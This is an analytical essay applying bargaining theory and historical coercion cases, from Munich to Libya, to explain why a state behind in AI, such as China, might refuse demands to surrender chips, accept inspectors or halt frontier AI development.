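# Why a lagging state would refuse demands to halt its AI development

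## What is a lagging state being asked to give up?

Compellence is the use of threats to make another state do something, or undo something it has already done. Deterrence uses threats to keep a state from acting in the first place. Governments have used compellence mostly in disputes over land and policy, but they could now use it over artificial intelligence. A state ahead in AI (the leader) may fear what its rival will do with the technology, or where the technology is heading regardless of who controls it. It could then demand that the state behind it (the lagging state) give up AI chips, let inspectors into its data centres, or stop developing its most capable models.

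A lagging state may refuse to give up its chips even though resisting could bring sanctions, sabotage or war, any of which might harm it more than losing the chips would today. States in this position often refuse. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 episodes in which one state demanded, under threat of military force, that another change the status quo in some material way. The target complied in full in 87 of them, or 41.4%. Challengers that spent more on their armed forces than their targets did got full compliance 36.2% of the time, against 59.6% for challengers that spent less. These are raw comparisons, and strong states may ask for more or pick harder fights, so they don't show that strength causes failure. Still, the results are hard to explain if a target only compares the harm from a fight with the value of what is demanded and gives in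 when the value is lower.

One explanation for refusal is that the state is being asked for a power-shifting concession, which would weaken it in later bargaining, beyond the value of the thing given up. Suppose a small kingdom holds a mountain pass with a fort on it, and a stronger neighbour demands the pass. The fort is the reason the neighbour has never invaded the valley behind it. If the kingdom gives up the pass, it will face the next demand, for the valley, from a much worse position. It might therefore refuse, even though the tolls from the pass are trivial and a war would be ruinous. A fishing ground of equal value would not be a power-shifting concession unless its income paid for the army.

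The neighbour might answer that it wants only the pass. A promise that compliance will bring neither punishment nor further demands is called an assurance. A threat works poorly without one, because a target that expects the same treatment either way has no reason to comply. But the kingdom needs the promise to hold after it has handed over the fort, when the neighbour can break it more easily. Bargaining theorists have used this problem to argue formally why states fight over things that look too small to fight for.

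Fear of later demands is one of several reasons a state might refuse to give up AI. Sechser lists several reasons scholars have given for thinking compellence is harder than deterrence, and only one concerns later demands: Barry Posen's point that giving in to a compellent threat invites future predation. Thomas Schelling, who distinguished the two kinds of threat in 1960, thought compellent threats were less believable because the challenger has to make the first move. Robert Art stressed humiliation. Others have pointed to people's reluctance to part with what they already have.

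### The three demands

The first possible demand is that the lagging state surrender the specialised AI chips it owns, or forgo those it would otherwise buy or make. Developers need these chips to train models and to run them for users. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told TIME that compute, the computing capacity these chips supply, is arguably the biggest single driver of AI progress. The American developer Anthropic attributes most past gains in AI capability to using more compute. Better algorithms also help, but Anthropic's *2028* (2026) points out that researchers find them by running experiments, which also take compute.

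The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips. Export controls work without the target's agreement, but a demand to surrender or forgo chips needs its cooperation. Even a state that only had to forgo new chips could lose a lot of computing power. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, which wants the American controls kept, importing three million H200 chips (made by the American firm Nvidia) in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

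A lagging state may also be asked to admit inspectors. Outsiders can learn a fair amount about a data centre without entering it. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite pictures to study a site in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips. From the type, size and number of the cooling units, they worked out how much heat the buildings could shed, and from that how much power the machines inside could draw. Sales records and estimates suggested which chips were installed. They put the site's computing capacity at about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That interval is wide, and this method can't show what the chips are computing. An inspector inside the building could count the machines and perhaps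 examine records of what they had run, so a leading state would want inspectors there, but the lagging state might not want to reveal that much.

The last demand is to stop frontier AI work, meaning research and training aimed at models that match or exceed the best existing ones. A state that stopped could keep using the models it already had. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) describes a milder version, "pacing", in which laboratories run frontier research below its maximum speed, for example under a cap on the compute they use for it (a halt would set this cap at zero), while they continue to deploy AI.

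How much a lagging state gives up by halting depends on whether the leader halts too. If only the lagging state stops, it falls further behind with every month it complies. If both stop and keep to the agreement, the gap between their best models stays roughly the same. The same instruction to a laboratory in Beijing can therefore be a large power-shifting concession or a small one, depending on what laboratories in San Francisco are doing.

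A request is also different from a threat, and a state's answer to a request is weak evidence of how it would answer a threat. In July 2026 a letter on slowing AI circulated in the United States. It called for ways to verify that a slowdown was really happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time, with tools built through international coordination (Fortune, 2026). This was a request for a mutual slowdown. But requests and threats can be hard to separate when a request comes with pressure. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down and also urged Washington to tighten chip controls on China. Chinese experts quoted in the state-run *Global Times* article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) read the American debate as an attempt at containment.

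Even if the threat were explicit, the two governments might disagree about whether it was compellence. Sechser counts a threat as compellent only if it aims to change material facts, so an order to unplug chips already in use is compellent, while a warning not to begin a new training run is deterrent. But governments often disagree about what the status quo is. The United States saw its threats against China in the 1950s as a defence of Taiwan; on a reading that Sechser reports from two critics of earlier research, China could take them as pressure to accept the division of its country. The leading state could similarly present a ban on more capable models as preserving the status quo. For a state whose laboratories are improving their models every year, the ban would take away the rate of progress it already has.

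### How far behind is China?

In late 2026 the United States is the leader and China the lagging state, and the gap in compute is very large. Cottier and Bye put Horinger, one of the biggest AI data centres in China, at about 7% of the capacity of the world's biggest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They measure capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same rated processing power. A Huawei Ascend 910C counts as roughly 0.76 and one of Nvidia's recent B200s as about 2.5. Horinger is still growing, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100-equivalents for early 2028, but Colossus 2 already has more than a million. These figures compare two sites rather than two countries, and Cottier and Bye think that two other Chinese data centres probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

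In May 2026 Anthropic cited an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans, which projected that Huawei would produce 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter export controls, so its choice of figures deserves some suspicion, but Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is nearly the same. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips that year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei at a little under 4% of Nvidia's total. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, that figure reaches only 6%.

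Both percentages compare one year's output from one company on each side, so they don't measure the total computing power each country can use. Nvidia sells to customers outside the United States, and Chinese laboratories still run foreign chips, some of which they obtained through gaps in the controls. American developers also have chips from Google and Amazon. Estimates of total national compute show a smaller gap. Parrack puts the American advantage at about nine to one, and Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at roughly seven to one.

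The gap between the models themselves looks tiny by comparison. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares them by their ratings on Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by human votes on a scale borrowed from chess. In March 2026 the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, stood at 1,503 and the top Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, at 1,464. The gap was 39 points, or 2.7%, up from 5 points in February 2025. The percentage is widely quoted but means little, because chess-style ratings have no natural zero. The standard chess formula gives a better measure of a 39-point gap. It predicts that voters would prefer the American model in about 56 of every 100 comparisons.

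That is close, but the measure is people's judgments of answers. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the platform, and harder tests can give a very different picture. In summer 2026, JPMorgan analysts quoted by Qi counted Kimi K3, from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, among several models close to the American frontier. American and British government testers examined the same model's hacking ability in July. One benchmark in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures whether a model, given a software vulnerability, can develop a complete attack exploiting it. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

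Analysts who measure the lag in time put it between these extremes. Wang estimates six to nine months, and Brookings says Chinese models trail by "several months or more".

A country with perhaps an eighth of the compute can be less than a year behind partly because a large advantage in compute produces a much smaller advantage in finished models. Parrack roughly estimates that the United States has nine times China's compute, but that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed up in proportion to the number of experiments running at once, so 3.5 times the compute might make research only 1.9 times as fast.

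A follower can also copy the leader. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of large-scale distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones, although it also credits their talent. If copying explains much of why Chinese models are so close to American ones, China's position is more fragile than the Arena ratings suggest, because American firms could learn to prevent it.

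Finally, a leaderboard compares individual answers and doesn't measure how many answers a country can produce. Parrack estimates that if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could still deploy about nine times as much AI across its economy and, if it chose, its armed forces.

China would thus lose something different under each demand. Surrendering chips would leave it with less of the resource it is shortest of. A one-sided halt would forfeit the contest in which it has stayed closest to the United States, and would leave the American advantage in chips intact. Inspectors would show Washington how short of compute China is, which outside analysts now have to estimate from rooftop cooling units.

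## Why can conceding cost more than the thing conceded?

The kingdom in the example above would risk a ruinous war over a pass whose tolls are trivial. Pride or stupidity sometimes explains such a choice, but a clear-headed ruler could also make it. The argument for this starts with the question of why states ever fight. War destroys things that both sides want, so whatever division of land or influence two states end up with after fighting, both would have done better to agree on it beforehand.

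Fearon (1995) illustrated the puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* with two players dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight, with a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each player (half of $100, minus $20). Any split that gives both players at least $31 is better for both than a fight.

A deal still exists when one player is weak, though that player does badly. If one player had an 80% chance of winning, fighting would be worth $60 to that player and nothing to the other, so both could accept any split that gave the strong player between $60 and $100. More generally, if state A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two states c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, both prefer peace under any deal that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. This assumes that war is costly, the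 prize is divisible, and neither state is risk-seeking. Fearon thought these assumptions were weak, since states that can't split a prize can usually pay each other or trade concessions on something else.

By this reasoning, a lagging state that expects to lose a fight should negotiate how many chips to give up and then do so. Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational states might still fail to reach a deal. One is private information. If both players feel sure of winning, each values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 will satisfy both. They could tell each other how strong they are, but each gains by exaggerating, so neither has much reason to believe the other. This probably explains some refusals, where the target thinks the threat is a bluff or thinks it can hold out longer than the challenger expects.

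The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise not to exploit the strength it will have later. This can happen even when each side knows everything about the other. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that private information explains some wars poorly. In 1939 Britain was becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted, and this made it more willing to fight. If the war had been caused by uncertainty about how much would satisfy Hitler, learning the answer should have made a settlement easier.

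### A promise the leader will later want to break

Suppose a leading state and a lagging state dispute a prize, such as influence over a region, that yields benefits worth 1 every year. Both states value a benefit next year at 0.9 times the same benefit now. Economists call this number the discount factor, d. Holding the whole prize forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − d), or 10.

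The lagging state has half of a prize worth 10, so the status quo is worth 5 to it. If the two states fought today, each would have a 50% chance of winning the whole prize for good, and the lagging state would lose 1 from the fighting. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to the lagging state, so it prefers the status quo.

Now the leader threatens war unless the lagging state makes a concession that would raise the leader's chance of winning any later war from 50% to 80%. If the lagging state complies, at best the leader lets it enjoy the entire prize in the first year, which is worth 1. From the second year on, the leader can make new demands, and it will take as much as it can without provoking a fight. That leaves the lagging state with what it could get by fighting with a 20% chance of winning, which is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. Discounted by a year, this is worth 0.9 today. Complying is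 therefore worth at most 1.9, while fighting now is worth 4.

The leader's odds wouldn't have to rise nearly as far as 80% for this to happen. Complying and fighting are equally good when the leader's chance of winning after the concession is about 0.567. Above that, the lagging state would rather fight now. Fearon derived the general condition for a state whose rival is growing stronger for outside reasons, such as faster economic growth, and it carries over to a shift that the concession itself causes. If p is the leader's chance of winning today, p′ its chance after compliance, and c the lagging state's cost of war, the lagging state prefers to fight when

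d × p′ − p > c × (1 − d)².

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is only 0.01, so a patient state that would lose little by fighting will go to war over quite a small shift in power. But if the state valued next year only half as much as this year, no shift in the odds, however large, would make it choose war.

The promise in this example fails because the leader will be able to gain by breaking it, and both states can see that in advance. Fearon's states understand each other's motives perfectly, so the problem doesn't depend on the leader being wicked or the lagging state suspecting that it is. The lagging state fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime once it is weaker, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would never have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled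 enough oil to have a strong hold over the US economy, which relied on it.

Powell worked out a condition for war that holds even if the leader doesn't take everything it can get, because it relies only on no state settling for less than it could win by fighting. Suppose the leader would also lose 1 by going to war. Today each state could secure 4 out of a total of 10 by fighting. The remaining 2 is the bargaining surplus, the amount the two states together avoid losing by staying at peace. After the concession, the leader could secure 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 by fighting, which is worth 6.3 when discounted by a year. That is 2.3 more than it could secure today. Because this gain exceeds the surplus of 2, no division of the prize would satisfy the lagging state today and still be honoured by the leader next year. Even if the leader took only what it could win by force, the lagging state would be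 left with 3.7, less than the 4 it could secure by fighting now.

A leader's restraint does help, though, because it raises the threshold at which fighting becomes the better choice. The concession would have to lift the leader's chance of winning above about 77%, rather than 57%. The true threshold for a given pair of states lies between these figures, depending on which state has more bargaining power in later negotiations.

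Powell used the same reasoning to reject the explanation that states fight because some prizes can't be divided. Two states that both want an indivisible island could avoid fighting by drawing lots for it, with each state's chance of winning the draw equal to its chance of winning a war. People similarly send contract disputes to arbitration to avoid the cost of a trial. States rarely settle disputes this way because the loser can ignore the result and fight anyway, which is also a commitment problem.

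### Conceding one slice at a time

If one large demand would frighten the lagging state into fighting, the leading state could instead make a series of small ones, which perhaps would not. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) studies this case, in which the thing that states bargain over is also a source of their strength.

In his model, two states share a territory. In each period one of them announces a new division, and the other either accepts it or goes to war. War eliminates one of the states, and the more territory a state holds, the more likely it is to win. If a state fights at once, its odds depend on the division before the latest demand, because its rival has not had time to turn its gains into military power. If it accepts, it faces the next demand from a weaker position.

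Fearon proved that in this model the threatened state never fights, even though each concession invites another. The proof assumes that the states can divide the territory as finely as they like and that small changes in territory make only small changes in the odds of winning a war. Each time, the state making demands asks for an amount too small to be worth a war. Schelling called this kind of behaviour "salami tactics".

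Each concession can be very small. Suppose that a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, with d = 0.9 and c = 1 as before. The threatened state will then give up 0.01 of the territory per period (c × (1 − d)²). If territory had no effect on power, it would give up 0.1 at once (c × (1 − d)), and the demands would stop there. So the state concedes only a tenth as much to the first demand because it knows that conceding will weaken it. But a rival that starts with half the territory still gains another 0.01 every period, and has all of it after about fifty periods.

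Whether a state that gives up territory piece by piece loses nearly all of it depends on how much military advantage extra resources bring. Under what scholars of international relations call offence dominance, a small lead in territory gives a state a much better chance of winning a war. Each concession therefore makes the next one harder to refuse, and the smaller state more or less disappears. Under defence dominance, extra territory adds little to a state's chance of winning. A state that has given up some land remains hard to beat and has less and less reason to give up more, so the two states usually settle at a stable and roughly equal division.

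Small concessions are impossible when territory can be divided only into a few large pieces, because giving up even one changes the balance of power abruptly. Fearon showed that a state that puts enough weight on the future will then refuse to give up even the smallest piece. A state can also refuse when land is perfectly divisible, if power jumps at some point. Fearon imagines two states with their capitals at opposite ends of a territory and a river halfway between them. Each state can defend itself as long as it holds its own bank, but an enemy with a foothold across the river can overrun the rest. A state that gives up the first strip of its bank therefore loses its capital too, even if the strip is worthless as farmland. Fearon gives the Golan Heights as a real example of such strategic territory. How a lagging state should respond to a demand depends a lot on whether AI has similar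 thresholds, beyond which a small lead becomes decisive.

A jump in power should lead to war only if the state making the demand is dissatisfied, meaning that it would rather fight than live with the present division. Otherwise the other state can refuse and nothing happens. In Fearon's model with large indivisible pieces, states therefore leave the border where it is when they are evenly matched or very unequal, and fight when power is moderately out of balance. In the example with the yearly prize, the leader has half the prize and a 50% chance of winning. If war would cost it 1, it gets 4 from fighting and 5 from peace, so its threat is a bluff. The threat becomes believable only if the leader finds the status quo worse than its share of the prize suggests, perhaps because it fears what its rival's AI will do.

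The other qualification is that the jump in power may have to be large. In Fearon's model, a sudden jump of any size can cause a war if the states are patient enough. Powell points out that this result depends on treating the damage from war as a one-time loss, which is negligible compared with the value of an endless future. He thinks it more natural to assume that war permanently destroys a share of the prize. To cause a war, the jump must then be at least as large as the share destroyed divided by the share that survives. If war destroyed a fifth of the prize, the rival's chance of winning would have to jump by at least 25 percentage points for war to be worth fighting. The threshold would be 50 points if war destroyed a third of the prize, and 100 points, from certain defeat to certain victory, if it destroyed half.

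Powell's correction makes it hard to explain one great power's resistance to another's demands as a preference for war over decline. A war between them could easily destroy more than half of what they were fighting over, and in that case no loss of power would make fighting the better choice.

### Refusing when war would be ruinous

A state that receives a threat can do something other than comply or fight. It can refuse and see what happens. Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, leaves this possibility out for the sake of simplicity: in his model the target gives in, or the two states go to war. (The model does offer one explanation for the finding, in his data on past threats, that stronger challengers got full compliance less often. Strength tempts a challenger to make larger and riskier demands.)

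Let q be the chance that the leader carries out its threat of war after a refusal. If it doesn't, the lagging state keeps the status quo. In the example with the yearly prize, the status quo is worth 5 and war is worth 5 − c, so refusing is worth 5 − q × c.

If the war would be ruinous, with c at 5, fighting is worth nothing to the lagging state, because its half chance of winning the prize only offsets the destruction. After the concession, with the leader's odds at 80%, fighting would be worth −3 (2 − 5). The leader could then demand the whole prize and get it, so complying is worth at most 1, from the first year. If the lagging state were certain that the leader would attack, it would comply. But refusing is worth 5 − 5q, which is more than 1 whenever q is below 0.8, so the state should refuse even when the threat has a three-in-four chance of leading to war.

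The following table repeats the calculation for wars of different cost, comparing in each case a concession that leaves the leader's chance of winning at 50% with one that raises it to 80%.

| Cost of war to the lagging state | Leader's chance of winning after the concession | Value of fighting now | Value of complying, at most | Refusing beats complying if q is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 4.6 | below 0.4 |
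| 1 | 80% | 4 | 1.9 | anything |
| 3 | 50% | 2 | 2.8 | below 0.73 |
| 3 | 80% | 2 | 1 | anything |
| 5 | 50% | 0 | 1 | below 0.8 |
| 5 | 80% | 0 | 1 | below 0.8 |

In the first four rows, the shift in power means that a state that would have given in to a sufficiently believable threat will now refuse any threat. The shift makes no difference in the last two rows, because war there is so destructive that a leading state certain to attack can already take everything. Worse odds of victory can't weaken the lagging state's position any further.

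If an attack would be ruinous, the lagging state's choice depends on whether it thinks further demands will follow once it complies. Suppose the leader could give a fully reliable assurance that none would, and that the thing it wanted was worth 0.5 to the lagging state over all future years. Complying would then be worth 4.5, and refusing would be better only if q, the probability of an attack, were below 0.1. The leader would therefore need to convince its rival that an attack was at least 10% likely, compared with at least 80% without the assurance.

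Nuclear weapons raise c far above 5. If complying still leaves the lagging state with 1 at most, it should refuse whenever q is below 4/c, so the worse war would be, the less credible a threat needs to be to make it comply. If war would mean a loss of 100, ten times the value of the whole prize, it should give in to a threat with more than a 4% chance of being real. Fear of nuclear war is thus a reason for the lagging state to comply as well as a reason for the leader not to attack. Refusal makes sense only if the leader's own fear of war lowers q faster than the destruction raises c. That is plausible when the leader would suffer just as badly, but the model can't show it because q is an input. The leader could instead threaten sanctions or sabotage, which would be less risky for it to carry out but would also do less harm to the lagging state.

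If this is right, a nuclear-armed lagging state that refuses is betting that the leader won't risk war, and it need not want war itself. A lower chance of victory matters little to it, because nobody would win such a war. It should worry more that a concession might let the leader make later threats at less risk to itself, for instance by helping the leader find ways to disarm the lagging state. The leader's next threat would then be more believable than this one.

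The case for refusing is weaker for a state that is confident its nuclear arsenal will stay secure. Fearon mentions the view, common among scholars, that nuclear weapons produce defence dominance between major powers. A state with a secure arsenal stays extremely dangerous to attack even if it loses land, money or chips. It should therefore lose less future bargaining power by conceding than the kingdom did when it lost its fort, and a series of concessions should stop well before the state has lost everything.

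Several assumptions in the example favour refusal. One is that a threat, once refused and not carried out, is never repeated. If the leader can repeat it every year with the same chance of following through, the risk of attack accumulates. With c at 5, refusing then beats complying only if the yearly chance of attack is below about 29%, compared with 80% for a single threat. The example also assumes that the leader's later threats are certain but the present one is doubtful. If later threats were doubtful too, the lagging state could comply now and refuse next time, so complying would be worth more than the table shows.

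It also assumes that each state acts as a single person. Powell shows that if accepting a deal would make a faction in power more likely to lose office, the faction may choose war even when the deal would be better for the country. A government might refuse to give up its chips for that reason even if it did not fear further demands. It might also refuse in order to build a reputation for being hard to coerce.

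### Could the states bargain over power itself?

If both sides can see that a shift in power will ruin the deal, the state that is about to become stronger could give up some of its strength. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, objected to the whole line of argument on this basis. He pointed out that most models let states divide the prize but not the weapons, money and positions that decide who would win a war, though real states negotiate over these things all the time.

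His own model has two periods, and the states bargain over two things, a territory, which they value for itself, and a stock of military resources, which matters only because it determines the odds of winning a war. If they can bargain only over the territory, a large enough shift in power leads to war, as in Fearon's and Powell's models. If they can also trade military resources, war never happens, however large or fast the shift would have been. The rising state gives up resources in the first period, which leaves it too weak to profit from behaving badly in the second, so it doesn't have to promise good behavior. Fearon had mentioned this possibility in 1995 without working it out.

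In the yearly-prize example, the leader is the state that would gain from the concession, and it could make a concession of its own at the same time. If war costs the lagging state 1, complying is at least as good for it as fighting, as long as the leader's chance of winning ends up no higher than about 57%. To make complying as good as being left alone, the leader would have to let its chance of winning fall to about 46%, slightly below where it started. A mutual halt to frontier AI work is a similar trade because the leader also gives up progress, whereas a one-sided halt offers the lagging state nothing to offset the power it loses.

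Chadefaux gives historical examples of such trades. After the First World War, the United States was building a fleet that would have overtaken Britain's, and relations between the two became tense. The five main naval powers agreed to limit their fleets under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, a settlement that involved destroying 15 existing and 11 unfinished ships. In 1951, France and Germany placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority that could monitor them and impose fines. Germany's economy could keep growing, but Germany would find it hard to turn that growth into arms without France noticing. Chadefaux suspects there are many more cases than the record shows, since states sometimes hold back from building power because they know how others would react.

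These examples show that great powers sometimes limit themselves, but not that a leading state would do so when it believes a threat will get it what it wants. Chadefaux himself lists several conditions under which the remedy fails.

Some sources of strength are hard to hand over, such as soldiers' experience and scientists' knowledge. Chadefaux doesn't think this usually prevents a deal, because knowledge is useful in war only in combination with material things, and states can adjust those, for example by scrapping ships, to reach whatever balance they like. Capabilities that come in large units are a bigger problem. A state can't reassure a neighbour by building only half of its first nuclear weapon. If the leader can give up only too little or too much, it either fails to satisfy the lagging state or puts itself in danger.

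The remedy can also fail when states want the source of power for its own sake, as they do money and economic growth. Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economy just to reassure its neighbours. He also found that, in such cases, Fearon's result that small concessions avoid war holds only if both states value the future equally. If the rising state is more impatient, it may be unwilling to give up enough today to offset the power its rival is about to lose, and war becomes possible again. AI seems to be a fairly good example of such a source of power, since the same chips can serve businesses and armed forces, though it's hard to say which of two governments is more patient.

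A state that weakens itself to reassure one rival also becomes weaker against all the others, so the more rivals it has, the more each concession harms it. If a leading state and a lagging state both agreed to limit their AI development, the leading state would still have to consider any third state that hadn't agreed.

Finally, governments answer to people at home. In 1930 Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, signed a follow-up to the Washington naval treaty, which many right-wing politicians and the army saw as a betrayal of Japan's growing influence. He was the target of an assassination attempt that year. Governments also change, and a new one may value military power more than its predecessor. Even if a lagging state trusted the present leader's restraint, it would have to ask whether and how quickly the next government could rebuild what this one had given up.

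## What have states done when told to give up sources of power?

If a concession is worse for a state when it leaves that state weaker, we would expect states to resist hardest when told to give up a source of their strength. Many states have faced such demands, and some gave in. The table compares five well-known cases.

| Target | What the other side wanted | How complying would shift power | What the target said | What followed |
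|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia, 1938 | Germany demanded the Sudetenland, on the Czech border | The country would lose its mountain frontier and most of its forts | It would end up under German domination | It conceded, and Germany occupied Prague within six months |
| Finland, 1939 | The Soviet Union demanded islands, a naval base and land near Leningrad | Finland would lose fortified land and have Soviet troops on its coast | It could cede a little land, but a foreign base would violate its neutrality | It refused, lost a war and more land, and stayed independent |
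| Japan, 1941 | The United States, which had cut off its oil, wanted it out of China and Indochina | Japan would lose its conquests and still depend on American oil | Manchuria and Korea would be at risk next | It attacked the United States and lost the war |
| Soviet Union, 1946 | The United States proposed international control of atomic energy | The Soviet Union would stop before it had a bomb, while the Americans kept theirs for a time | The Americans should destroy their bombs first | It refused, and tested a bomb in 1949 |
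| Libya, 2003 | The United States and Britain wanted an end to its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes | Libya would lose a possible future deterrent, but little strength it already had | It wanted a promise that the United States would not seek regime change | It complied, and its government fell in 2011 after NATO intervened |

### Czechoslovakia and Finland

In 1938 Czechoslovakia's government agreed to give up the Sudetenland even though it knew what it would lose. Most of the country's three million Germans lived in the region, which also contained the mountains and forts that protected Prague. On 20 September the government rejected a British and French plan to hand the region to Germany. That night Britain and France told President Beneš not to expect their help if war came, and the next day his government accepted the plan. Hitler said publicly that this was his last territorial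 claim in Europe. In March 1939 German leaders threatened to bomb Prague, and Beneš's successor, Emil Hácha, signed away what remained of the Czech lands.

Powell (2006) cites Czechoslovakia's fate at Munich as an example of bargaining over something that affects future bargaining power. Germany's second demand was much larger than its first, and by then Czechoslovakia could do little to resist. Conceding doesn't contradict the theory, since a disastrous concession may still be better than refusing. Without France, Czechoslovakia had very little to gain by fighting Germany in 1938.

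Historians disagree about how much the forts mattered. Czechoslovakia hadn't finished building them, and Germany's annexation of Austria in March 1938 had exposed its weakly fortified southern border. If the country was already indefensible without allies, it lost its power to resist when France deserted it, and giving up the Sudetenland made little further difference.

A year later Finland faced a similar choice. Stalin wanted to protect Leningrad, about 30 kilometres from the Finnish border, against a German attack. He demanded islands in the Gulf of Finland, a naval base at Hankö, and a new border on the Karelian Isthmus, the strip of land between the two countries where Finland had built its main defences. In exchange he offered about twice as much land farther north, but it was mostly forest, while the land he wanted stood between the Red Army and Helsinki.

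The two sides negotiated for weeks. According to Sechser, Soviet negotiators at one point went over a map, asking whether the Finns would give up this island or that one. The Finns saw that the Soviets were trying to find out how much Finland would concede, and refused to cooperate. The Soviet Union invaded on 30 November 1939. The war lasted a little over three months and killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers and about 25,000 Finns. Finland then had to cede around a tenth of its territory, more than Stalin had originally demanded.

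Finland's refusal looks better when compared with what happened to its neighbours. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania received Soviet demands for military bases that same autumn and accepted them. Soviet troops were already in all three countries when Stalin demanded new governments there in June 1940, and by August he had annexed all three. Finland kept its independence. According to History Today's review of Kimmo Rentola's *How Finland Survived Stalin*, the Winter War was one of three occasions on which Stalin stopped short of his original intentions for Finland.

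This comparison is the strongest evidence in the five cases for the power-shift reading, but the Baltic states were smaller and harder to defend than Finland, so they might have lost their independence whatever they answered. Historians also disagree about what Stalin wanted from Finland. At the start of the war he set up a puppet Finnish government under the exiled communist Otto Kuusinen. Some take this as evidence that he had meant to take over the whole country, and others think he improvised it after talks failed.

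Not all Finnish leaders thought that conceding would be fatal. Marshal Mannerheim, who would command the army, and Juho Kusti Paasikivi, the chief negotiator, wanted to offer more. The foreign minister, Eljas Erkko, thought the Soviets were bluffing. To the extent that Erkko's view prevailed, Finland refused because it misjudged the threat, and the commitment problem mattered less. Sechser concludes that both sides overplayed their hands.

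### Japan, the Soviet Union and Libya

In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, which cut off the country's access to American oil, about 80% of the oil it bought. The United States wanted Japan to withdraw its forces from Indochina and China. In October the army minister, Hideki Tojo, who became prime minister a few days later, told the cabinet that giving in would endanger Japan's puppet state in Manchuria and then its hold on Korea. His argument resembles the fear of later demands in the kingdom example, where losing the pass exposes the valley.

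But Japan couldn't refuse and keep what it had. Its navy was using up its oil reserves, and in September the naval chief of staff, Osami Nagano, warned other leaders that Japan was getting weaker while its enemy got stronger. The embargo was causing this decline. Withdrawing from China might have ended the embargo, but it would have left Japan dependent on American oil. So the power-shift argument better explains why Japan didn't wait than why it didn't comply.

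In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) doubt that the standard argument fits Japan. In Fearon's and Powell's models, a rising state has good reason to keep the peace while its power grows. Japan had been rising but still went to war, so they look for an economic explanation. The two views are compatible if the embargo turned Japan from a rising state into a declining one. Some historians put more weight on politics in Tokyo. The army had been fighting in China for four years, and a government that ordered it home might not have survived.

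In 1946 the United States proposed, rather than demanded, that the Soviet Union and every other country put the dangerous parts of their atomic industries under an international authority. The American financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations. The authority would own or manage these parts, starting with the uranium mines, and could inspect any country. No state could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

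Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, and work out controls afterwards. Each government wanted the other to take the risk of going first. Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would have halted its work while the United States was the only country with bombs. Even after the United States had scrapped them, American scientists would have known how to build more, and Soviet scientists might not have.

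The power-shift reading fits these positions well, but Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Many historians conclude that Stalin would have rejected any terms. Others attribute the refusal to the plan itself, especially the loss of the veto, or to the Soviet habit of secrecy. The Soviet Union also gave up little by refusing, because Baruch's plan came with no threat of attack.

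Libya gave up its nuclear programme, though this may not have shifted power very much, since much of the equipment was still unassembled and the country was years from having a bomb. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro write in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that before dismantling the programme, Muammar Gadhafi repeatedly asked for, and received, assurances that the United States would not press for regime change. They add that the United States arguably broke this promise in 2011, when it intervened against his government during an uprising. In the month of the intervention, North Korea's foreign ministry called the earlier deal a trick for disarming a country before attacking it.

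Analysts disagree about whether Gadhafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme out of fear after the invasion of Iraq months earlier, or to end years of sanctions. It is also unclear whether keeping the programme would have saved him. A bomb might have deterred NATO, but Libya had struggled to make progress towards one and might not have had it by 2011.

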